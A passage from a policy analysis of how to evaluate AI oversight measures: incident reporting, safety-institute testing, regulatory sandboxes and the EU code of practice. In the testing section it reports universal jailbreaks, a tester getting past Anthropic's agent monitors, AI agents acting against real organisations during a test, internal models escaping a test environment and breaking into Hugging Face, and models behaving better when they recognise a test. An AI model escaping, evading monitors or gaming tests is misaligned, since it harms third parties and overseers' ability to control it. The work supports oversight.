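Companies object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. Much of what evaluators need is less sensitive than it sounds, because the dates of a fault and its repair reveal little about how a model works. For more sensitive information, a law can give evaluators access without requiring publication. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A further clause could let a named evaluator read a random sample of the full versions to check whether the redacted material was secret or merely embarrassing.

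Security is a stronger objection, because a thief could learn about weaknesses at every frontier developer by stealing one collection of incident reports. The reporting body could keep the technical descriptions offline and give evaluators a separate file with each incident's date, severity and type of cause. Evaluators who need more could work in a secure room, as researchers with Scottish health records do, but the pandemic closed those rooms and interrupted studies by Beeston and colleagues.

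Cost is the easiest objection to answer when the data already exists. Scotland's best evidence on its minimum alcohol price came from death and hospital records that the state would have kept anyway. AI has no such records, so a reporting law has to cover the cost of creating them. New York City tried to save this money, and three years after its law took effect, the city still can't say how many employers are breaking it. A small law may not warrant an evaluation with nineteen studies, but it can at least require a standard form and an archive.

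Companies may put off spending on compliance if an expiry clause means the law could lapse in five years, and a regulator with an uncertain future will struggle to hire engineers. Opponents also know when to lobby against renewal. In Scotland, however, the clause made the law more secure. Beeston and colleagues report that the UK Supreme Court considered the review and expiry clauses important when it upheld the policy, because they showed that the policy's future would depend on its results.

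That argument works best for a policy whose effects appear before the vote. Alcohol deaths happen every month, but a law meant to prevent rare AI catastrophes would produce little evidence of its effect in five years. If such a law expires unless someone proves that it works, an inconclusive study or a deadlocked parliament is enough to end it.

Expiry dates therefore suit the parts of an AI law that are burdensome and whose effects can be judged quickly, such as a requirement to wait a fixed number of weeks before releasing a model. They are a poor fit for incident reporting, because the data would stop when the duty to report lapsed. For incident reporting, legislators could instead require a vote after the review but keep the duty in force if no vote takes place.

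## Safety institutes and outside testing

A reporting duty relies on developers to notice their own failures, whereas safety institutes and private testers such as METR look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards themselves, often before a model is released. In Britain and the United States, this testing is largely voluntary, and developers have no general duty to act on what the testers find.

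### Two routes to less harm

An institute that finds a flaw has not yet made anyone safer. Its most direct route to doing so goes through the developer:

Access to the model → a finding → a response by the developer → a check that the fix works → less harm

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes two ways that test findings can lead to action. A developer can learn how testers got round its safeguards and strengthen them. Government officials can learn what new models can do and prepare for it, for instance by warning hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack or by proposing a law. The government route can work even when the developer ignores the finding.

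Each route is a chain of steps, so the steps' success rates multiply. Suppose testers find half of a model's dangerous flaws, the developer responds to a fifth of those findings, and half of the fixes work. Testing then removes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 percent of the flaws. Hiring more testers to find 75 percent of the flaws would raise that to 7.5 percent, while getting the developer to respond to 80 percent of the original findings would raise it to 20 percent. With figures like these, extra staff would remove more flaws by pressing developers to respond than by running more tests.

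Testing can also cause harm. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine test of cyber skills, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it has since changed the security of its testing systems. An evaluator should count such incidents against the institute. False reassurance is a less visible harm. The institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, insist in *Our First Year* (2024) that its tests are not "government safety certificates", but a customer who hears that the government tested a model may well assume it was certified as safe.

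### What the two institutes publish

Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year but could not publish every result because many contain sensitive material. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses two years of tests to show how models' abilities have grown.

The institute's blog had about 40 posts in 2026 up to late October. Most describe what models can do, how to test them, or whom the institute is working with. Judging by titles and summaries, none is about a developer changing a model because of a finding. The closest posts are one from July on weaknesses in companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, and one from 2025 on work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve security. Readers can therefore learn much more about access and findings than about how developers respond, on which there is very little.

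The American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 tests, some of them on unreleased models. The number of tests is a measure of output, like the number of smoke alarms given away in London.

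The centre has published some results, including a comparison of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. But *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that TRAINS, a multi-agency testing task force, has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. The government also has a framework for judging which frontier models companies can release. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) describes 132 pages of records that officials handed over after a lawsuit, and says the framework is still almost entirely secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether tests have changed any release decisions.

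### What happened after 179 serious findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues looked for the missing responses. They collected 449 test reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from these reports and narrowed them down in stages.

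| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also meet criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public | 154 (86%) |

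A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and attribute it explicitly. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy and found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent. Only one of these cases involved binding action. This suggests that the findings also have little effect through government, at least where outsiders can see it.

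Companies will find it hard to dismiss the standard for an adverse finding, since it comes from their own frameworks. Deciding whether a hazard is "credible" or a response "proportionate" still takes judgement, and another team might reach somewhat different totals.

Companies may have acted on some of the warnings counted in the 86 percent. A company may close a security hole without announcing that it existed, or fix the flaw in its next model without crediting anyone. Confidentiality can also hide responses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI's outside testers needed the company's approval to publish work from the period before release. If a tester finds a flaw in that period and the company fixes it at once, both the flaw and the fix might stay out of public reports, and therefore out of the count.

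On the public evidence, anywhere from 14 to 100 percent of the serious findings could have led to some response. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share would be (25 + 77) / 179 = 57 percent. Researchers studying New York City's law on hiring algorithms ended up with a similar range, for much the same reason.

The 25 documented responses may also overstate the effect of outside testing. Some of the fixes may not work, and a company may have already found the same flaw itself and been about to fix it. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify.

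### Fixes that developers have documented

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much the public can learn about outside testing of a model. AISI's testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards on a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks. AISI could not confirm this because a configuration problem prevented it from testing the final version properly.

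Outside testers had access and found a problem, and OpenAI responded with a fix, but nobody independently checked it. The fix may have been excellent, but an evaluator would have to record it as unverified, and customers had to take OpenAI's word that it worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The security firm Penligent, summarising the card, notes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. AISI expected further attempts to find similar ones, even after OpenAI had dealt with those AISI reported.

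A developer can truthfully say that it has fixed every reported attack while new attacks of the same kind remain easy to find. Repeating the old attacks won't reveal this. A better measure is how many hours a fresh team needs to find a new attack.

Testers also get faster, so in each round they should attack an old model with its old safeguards as well as the new model. Suppose the old model took six hours to break last year and takes two now, while the new model takes twelve. The new safeguards are then about six times as hard to break as the old ones. Comparing the new model's twelve hours with last year's six would make them seem only twice as hard, because the testers have become three times as fast since then.

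*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their novelty matters for judging whether the test made a difference, because a developer could fix vulnerabilities it already knew about without an outside test.

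### Access without usable evidence

Charnock and colleagues call the arrangement at Anthropic an embedded assessment, in which independent testers get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like employees, usually on site. They argue for making these assessments continuous. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such testers.

An agreement to let testers in doesn't guarantee that they will learn much, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much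 material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If success were measured by the number of access agreements, this investigation would count as a success despite these limits.

Test results are even weaker evidence when a model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo tests models itself and would benefit from such access, but the argument holds for any tester.

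Outsiders can check even less when something goes wrong inside a company. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing their models' break-ins at other organisations, but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give testers anything they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. A list of those refusals would help an evaluator, because a clean result means much less if testers asked for six things and received two.

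### Who controls the findings

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places testing on a scale of independence, from a company's own staff through contractors to outsiders with no ties to it. The auditors promised in the White House Accord would be contractors on this scale, since each company hires its own. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's plans for outside testers will amount to meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science.

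Independent testers often get less access to models. METR tested models from China's DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without company involvement, but it has tested several OpenAI models in partnership with OpenAI. Testers who don't need a company's permission can publish freely, but they usually can't examine a model until it is released. Those given earlier access depend on the company to invite them back, and may soften their reports without being asked to.

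As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded testers publish detailed findings at least every quarter and that the developer be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The testers would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

Government institutes face political pressure. The US centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may get early warnings to the president's staff sooner, but it could also make it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses a company the administration favours. If the centre logged each finding on the day testers made it, in a record that political staff couldn't edit, an evaluator could at least see whether some findings had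 been held back.

### A register, retests and a record of decisions

A log of that kind is also the most useful thing an institute could add for evaluators. It can be private, as long as staff fill it in at the time and a named outsider can read it.

| Event | What the institute records | What an evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What testers asked for, what they received, and the reason for any refusal | Whether a clean result means much |
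| What the developer already knows | A sealed list of known flaws, which the developer deposits before the test | Whether outside testing adds anything |
| Finding | Date, severity, model version and hours of work | Whether flaws are getting harder to find |
| Notice to the developer | Date, and whether it came before release | Whether early warnings get better responses |
| Response | What the developer changed and when, or why it did nothing | Which findings lead to fixes |
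| Retest | Result on the released version, for the old attack and for new ones like it | Whether the fixes work |
| Decision | What the company or officials planned before the result, and what they did after it | Whether testing changes releases or policy |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes something similar for private testers that a public body would designate and oversee. After an adverse finding, the company would document what it had done and why. The testers would then retest and check that the fix had not caused related faults. Only the company and the oversight body would get the full record, but anonymous totals would be shared more widely.

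An institute could publish how many serious findings it made, how many the developer fixed within 60 days, and how many of those fixes passed a retest. These totals would narrow the range of 14 to 100 percent without revealing secrets.

A developer could pad the sealed list of known flaws with vague entries and later claim to have known about everything. The institute should accept an entry only if it is specific enough for an engineer to reproduce the flaw.

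To show whether outside tests influence decisions, the record has to start before anyone knows the results. The company writes down its planned release date and safeguards, and officials write down what they intend to do. If the company then releases the model three weeks late with a new filter, evaluators can use process tracing to investigate whether the test results led to those changes. If nobody ever departs from the plan, the tests are probably not influencing decisions.

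Before a new register exists, evaluators could draw 40 of the 154 undocumented cases at random and ask the companies, in confidence, for dated proof of a fix. If the companies could supply proof for 20 of the 40, the estimated share of all 154 cases with such proof would be about half, give or take 13 percentage points.

### Comparisons an institute could run

Comparing models that an institute has tested with models that it hasn't is likely to mislead. In 2024 AISI said it chose systems that were likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Those systems are probably also the most dangerous, so testing could appear to make models less safe.

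It is also hard to tell from public sources which models nobody has tested. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no disclosure at all for 813 of the models, but the companies may have tested some of them privately.

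Comparing findings that reach the developer before release with those that arrive after it is more promising. A company can still hold back an unreleased model, so early findings may get faster and more thorough fixes. But testers may also rush out their most alarming results before the launch, which would skew the comparison. Evaluators could reduce this problem by comparing findings of similar severity from the two weeks before and the two weeks after launch, when timing depends more on when testers happened to finish. The result would help an institute decide how hard to bargain for early access.

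A lottery can show how often quick tests miss what slower ones would catch, which AISI has called an open question. In 2024 the institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, standard tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Models that pass the quick tests therefore never get the slow ones, so the institute doesn't learn what the quick tests missed.

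A safety institute could estimate how often its quick tests miss serious flaws by running standard tests on a random sample of the cases that pass. Suppose models pass 40 quick tests in a year, each covering one model and one type of risk. The institute picks ten of these at random for standard testing and finds serious flaws in two. The best estimate is that the quick tests missed serious flaws in eight of the 40, though the true number could be anywhere from two to 20. A second year of sampling would narrow that range, and the ten extra tests would be of some use in the meantime.

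Testers could also use a lottery to find out whether promising a retest makes developers fix more problems. They would report every finding immediately, but promise a retest after 30 days only for findings chosen by lottery. After 90 days they would check all the findings without warning. They would need about 260 findings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 28 percent in the share of findings fixed. Casper and colleagues found only 179 serious ones in three and a half years of published work, so several institutes would have to pool their findings or include less serious ones.

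### Warnings that nobody acts on

A finding reduces risk only if it changes a decision. Publishing a weakness that the developer doesn't fix may even increase risk, because it could help attackers.

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more broadly that outside testing rests on the assumption that companies may carry on until somebody shows a particular system to be dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. The objection is stronger if developers are free to ignore the proof, because testers would then have to demonstrate the danger and still hope that the company acted on it.

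Ilott and Leung would answer that tests give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Some of the value may also come later, for example if legislators write a better law in 2028 because testers kept careful records in 2026. This is a fair defence of a young institute, but it becomes less convincing each year that governments collect findings and take almost no binding action on them.

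Casper and colleagues compare testing organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. They also propose that serious concerns a developer leaves unresolved go to its board and, if that fails, to a government body.

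As a modest first step, a government could require developers to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, much as they could reply to notices under the reporting duty. Evaluators could then track the findings that developers refused to act on and count how many later led to incidents. A high count would give the government good grounds for requiring developers to act on some findings, while a very low one might mean that testers are raising alarms about the wrong things.

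## Regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes let firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision before they sell it widely. They mostly attract start-ups and other small firms, whereas safety institutes deal with a handful of very large developers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first sandbox in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Because a popular sandbox has more applicants than places, evaluators can often find a comparison group. The best evidence so far, however, is about how much money the firms raise.

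### What a sandbox is for

Governments hope that sandboxes will speed up innovation, make the law clearer to firms, help regulators learn about new technology and make products safer. A sandbox can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. For example, if a test shows that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and the firm abandons the product, the sandbox has protected patients but has not sped up innovation. Evaluators therefore need a separate outcome measure for each aim.

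| Aim | Outcome to measure | Figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faster innovation | Time from application to first sale, compared with similar products outside | Number of applicants |
| Legal certainty | How often inspectors later uphold the advice that sandbox staff gave | Firms' satisfaction with the advice |
| Learning by the regulator | Guidance that officials changed because of a case, and whether other firms find it clearer | Number of reports |
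| Safer products | Serious incidents after firms leave, in relation to how much people use the product | Faults that staff found during the test |

Application counts are usually the first figures officials have. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that two FCA services had received more applications by mid-2026 than in all of 2025, and that 37 percent involved AI. Firms evidently want a regulator's advice, but these figures don't measure what the advice achieves.

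Many sandboxes are also poorly designed for learning. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based on a workshop and experts' written comments, reports one contributor's objection that a sandbox typically has no research question or hypothesis. The contributor wants each applicant to name the specific issue its project should clarify. An evaluator could then check whether officials had settled that issue by the end of the project.

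### What the British financial sandbox achieved

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. It examined the FCA's first five groups of firms, 118 in all, which entered the sandbox between late 2016 and early 2019. The main analysis excluded large companies such as HSBC and firms with incomplete records. It used data on how much money each of the remaining 56 firms raised in every quarter from 2014 to mid-2019.

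Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues first compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA had accepted both groups, so this comparison removes much of the difference between firms that a regulator accepts and firms that it rejects. They then compared 54 participants with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location. Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Participants raised about 15 percent more capital after entry, and their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6 percent. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that participants were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

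The 15 percent estimate is less certain than the estimate of 3 points. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. This makes the percentage depend partly on whether they count money in dollars or in millions of dollars. They report that other ways of handling the zeros gave similar results.

Without such a comparison group, the benefit looks far larger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats a claim that firms that successfully completed testing in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The study's estimate amounts to 1.15 times as much. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but self-selection probably explains most of the difference. Ambitious firms apply, the FCA chooses promising ones, and the larger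 figure includes only those that completed testing successfully.

Hellmann and colleagues doubt even the smaller benefit. They studied the same five groups with partly different data and found that participants had more employees than similar firms and were somewhat more likely to raise money. But participants didn't grow or raise money significantly more after they entered, which suggests that the sandbox mainly selected firms that were already strong. The fundraising analysis covered only 38 participants, though, and its estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the quarterly chance of raising money runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found.

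Neither study measured harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess effects on consumers or on financial stability. Funding can't be used to measure those effects, because investors want to know whether a product will win approval and sell. A risky lending app that gets through the regulator's checks quickly may attract as much money as a safe one. In the British data, funding rose in the first quarter after entry, but tests lasted six months, so early investors committed money before anyone knew the results.

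### What the EU's AI Act requires

Every EU country must set up a sandbox for AI or join another country's by 2 August 2027 (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The deadline was 2 August 2026 until the EU amended the text in July 2026.

Only one of the 27 EU countries had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It was probably Spain's, since Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, names it as the only one running. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. The count depends on the definition of "working", since the Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox as operational a year earlier.

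Article 57 lists five objectives: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, evidence-based learning by regulators, and faster access to the EU market. Safer products are not among them, although other paragraphs require authorities to help firms identify risks and allow authorities to stop a test if a significant risk can't be reduced enough. An evaluator who judged the sandboxes only by their listed objectives would therefore not have to check whether any product had become safer.

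The article also requires two kinds of report. One is an exit report, which the authority writes when a firm leaves, covering the activities, results and lessons. The firm can use it as evidence that its product complies with the law, but under the draft rules it does not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. The European Commission can read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the authority can publish it only if both the authority and the firm agree. A firm whose test went badly has good reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably make the sandbox look more successful than it is.

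Each authority must also report every year on results, incidents and lessons, and publish the report or an abstract. The first report is due a year after the sandbox opens, so a country that only just meets the deadline for opening one has until August 2028. Authorities could partly correct the bias in the exit reports by stating in the annual report how many firms refused to let theirs be published, and in how many of those cases staff had found a serious fault.

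Article 57 of the EU AI Act could bias a count of the faults found in firms' products after the firms leave a sandbox. It requires inspectors to take exit reports from the sandbox "positively into account" so that they can approve products faster. If inspectors therefore examine participants' products less thoroughly, they will find fewer faults even if the products are no safer. An evaluator would need separate testers who don't know which firms took part.

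In December 2025, Spain's authority drew on its sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. To test whether the guidelines help, the authority could give them to a random half of a group of volunteer firms, ask every firm to prepare the paperwork for the same invented product, and compare the number of mistakes in the two groups.

Marcelin notes that Britain and Norway had set up sandboxes for AI products by 2022, so some early participants may have been selling their products for years. Tracing those participants would help the EU estimate how often such products cause incidents, and therefore how many firms an evaluation of its own sandboxes would need.

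### Drawing lots for 60 places

Suppose a sandbox has 60 places and 200 eligible applicants, and the authority fills the places by lottery. Two years later, 28 of the 140 products left out, or 20 percent, have caused a serious incident. The evaluator would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the rate among participants were about 5 percent, or three of the 60 products.

The calculation starts with how far apart the two rates could be by luck. With 31 incidents among 200 products, the overall rate is 15.5 percent. If the sandbox had no effect, the gap between the groups would have a standard deviation of

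√(0.155 × 0.845 × (1/60 + 1/140)) = 0.056

To be significant at the 5 percent level, the gap has to exceed 1.96 × 0.056 = 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. If the true rates are 20 and 5 percent, the gap will average 15 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so it will exceed 11 points about 82 percent of the time.

A sandbox that prevented three quarters of serious incidents would be remarkably effective. The table shows the odds for smaller effects. The last column assumes that 30 percent of applicants still get a place.

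| Incident rate among participants (20% among those left out) | Chance of detecting the effect with 200 applicants | Applicants needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 190 |
| 10% | 40% | 490 |
| 15% | 12% | 2,190 |

Evaluators could learn more from the same 200 firms by scoring each product for safety instead of recording only whether it caused an incident. They would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations (2.80 × √(1/60 + 1/140)), a moderate effect. They would still need evidence that products with better scores cause less harm.

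Admitting firms by lottery may raise a legal problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, AI sandboxes must be open to any applicant that meets transparent and fair eligibility and selection criteria. Officials could publish a lottery as one of those criteria, but a firm that met all the others might challenge its exclusion. They could avoid the dispute by accepting every eligible firm and drawing lots only for the order of entry, but the comparison would then last only until the next group entered.

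### Pooling countries and following firms after they leave

Most countries will not have 200 applicants. If each had 40 applicants for 12 places, about 13 countries would have to combine their results for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a sandbox had cut the incident rate from 20 to 10 percent. Each country should hold its own draw, and evaluators should compare applicants who won places with those who did not in the same country, because products and reporting habits differ across borders.

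The countries would also need one definition of a serious incident, one follow-up date and a shared list of applicants. Marcelin warns that firms may seek out the least strict sandbox, and a firm that lost the draw in Spain could apply in Portugal. Evaluators should still count that firm in Spain's comparison group, because otherwise the group would lose its most determined firms.

EU governments have recently made such cooperation somewhat easier. In early December 2026 they agreed on a non-binding recommendation for sandboxes of all kinds, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that it encourages cross-border schemes and joint guidance on how to evaluate them. The Commission could do more through its implementing regulation for AI sandboxes, which is meant to set common rules for all of them, according to the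 EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026). Those rules could include a standard incident form.

Most harm from a product will occur after the firm leaves the sandbox, when the exit report is finished. Authorities should therefore make two years of incident reporting a condition of applying, so that it also covers applicants who are not admitted. Those firms have little reason to cooperate. Suppose 28 of 140 such firms have an incident, half of those 28 stop replying, and everyone else answers. The evaluator would count 14 incidents among 126 firms, or 11 percent instead of 20, and a sandbox that had cut the rate to 10 percent would appear to have had almost no effect. Paying firms a small sum for each reply would help, as would searching court records and customer complaints.

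A sandbox can also increase the number of products that reach the market. Suppose 50 of the 60 winners launch their product but only 70 of the 140 losers do, and a fifth of the launched products in each group cause an incident. The incident rate per applicant is then 17 percent for winners (10 of 60) and 10 percent for losers (14 of 140), although no product has become more dangerous. Evaluators should report incidents both per applicant and per launched product. The rate per launched product is weaker evidence because the sandbox may have influenced which products were launched.

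### Who applies, and whom a lottery turns away

A lottery stops the regulator from choosing which firms enter a sandbox, but firms still decide whether to apply. Careful companies may be more willing to apply than companies with something to hide. The results can still show whether a voluntary sandbox helps the firms that volunteer, but they may not predict the effects of a compulsory one, because reluctant firms could respond quite differently.

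Firms that lose the lottery may benefit too. Hellmann and colleagues found that after a start-up entered the British sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and more of the other firms there raised money. If an AI sandbox produces good public guidance, the losers can follow it, so comparing winners with losers would understate the sandbox's benefit, just as copying between developers hides the effect of audits.

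An objection that is harder to answer is that the lottery may exclude the product that most needs supervision, such as software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first. A rejected firm may face little other scrutiny under the AI Act until the Act's main duties for such systems apply in December 2027.

The authority could admit the most dangerous products directly and draw lots for the remaining places. If it reserved 15 of the 60 places, the chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 5 percent would drop from 82 to 71 percent, and the result would not apply to the products admitted directly. It could instead give risky products better odds by holding separate draws, with 30 places for the 40 riskiest products and 30 for the other 160. It would then compare admitted and unadmitted products within each group, though ten of the riskiest would still not get a place.

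Selection by regulators can have the same drawback. The FCA chose firms for genuine innovation, benefit to consumers and need for support, so it could also have turned away a dangerous product that was not very original. Whichever selection method an authority uses, it can give inspectors a list of the risky products it did not admit. Inspections would make the rejected firms safer and the sandbox's effect harder to detect, but that is better than leaving a known danger unsupervised to get a cleaner comparison.

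## Codes of practice and company commitments

A sandbox or model test covers one product at a time, while a code of practice sets out a company's promises about handling all its models. These promises can be precise enough for outsiders to check or so loose that no company could break them. The experts drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI made it much easier to evaluate, then three months later removed most of what they had added.

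### What Article 56 asks for

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office must aim for codes that state specific objectives and contain commitments, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". Signatories should report regularly on what they have done and on the outcomes. The AI Office and a board of national representatives then monitor and evaluate the code. These provisions give an evaluator objectives, indicators, regular data and an audience for the results, but the words "as appropriate" allowed the drafters to leave out the indicators.

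Independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted the code, and about 1,000 stakeholders commented on their work. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in December 2024, included preliminary examples of indicators, 49 of them in the part for the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The chairs said the indicators were subject to revision and asked for feedback.

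Most of the 49 were measures of resources or outputs. One was the "Percentage of Commitments 6—21 that have procedures detailed in the Framework", with a target of 100 percent. The framework is the company's own document on how it manages severe risks, so a company could have reached the target by writing a longer document. Another was the "Percentage of internal staff hours spent on exploratory safety research", with a target of 10 percent for larger companies.

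Perhaps half a dozen indicators measured outcomes. The most useful one covered companies' reviews of their own frameworks, which would take place every six months. It required that "Concerns identified during the adequacy and adherence assessments are addressed" before the model's release or the next review, whichever came first.

| Indicator in the second draft | Target | Type | How a company could meet it without becoming safer |
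|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments with written procedures | 100% | Output | Write vague procedures |
| Tests for the highest risk tier that the company repeats every six months | 100% | Output | Repeat tests that have become too easy |
| Engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities in tests, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | Resource | Assign more people than the work needs |
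| Access points to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that have the required security controls | 100% | Outcome | Leave some access points off the list |
| Time until outside assessors can examine a released model | 30 days | Outcome | Give access on time but too little support to find much |
| Concerns from the six-monthly reviews that the company has dealt with | All, by the deadline | Outcome | Raise fewer concerns |

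Some indicators would have been misleading. One required a company's framework to be comparable in rigour to those of similar companies, so companies that all weakened their frameworks together would still have passed. Another required positive results from the six-monthly reviews, which a company's own staff could carry out.

Three of the most important commitments had no indicators: putting safeguards in place, deciding whether to release a model, and reporting serious incidents. The drafters said an "outcome-based approach" to safeguards was probably the most effective, because a fixed list would go out of date, but they didn't propose an outcome to measure.

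### Why the indicators disappeared

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, had no indicators. The chairs explained briefly in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. They were also trying to shorten and simplify the code. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), they stressed balancing clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changes. The trade body techUK (2025) listed the loss of the indicators among the major changes. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the drafters moved some of the copyright indicators into the text of the measures.

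Companies had objected to many of the indicators. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers wrote that the commitments, measures and indicators risked creating an overly complex and burdensome system. They wanted to repeat tests after material changes to a model instead of every six months, and to review their frameworks once a year at most. They also asked the drafters to delete several indicators, including the one that compared frameworks and one that called for a positive assessment by an external auditor.

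In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that requiring a percentage of engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage automation. This is a strong objection, because an indicator based on hours would fall if a company automated its tests, cut the work from 1,000 hours to 200 and found more flaws. But it supports measuring the flaws found, and it doesn't apply to the indicators on security controls or unresolved concerns.

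The objection to fixed testing dates is weaker from an evaluator's point of view. If companies repeat tests only after a "material" change, they decide what counts as material, and nobody gets a regular series of results. A less demanding compromise would have been to repeat a small, fixed set of tests every six months and the rest when something changed.

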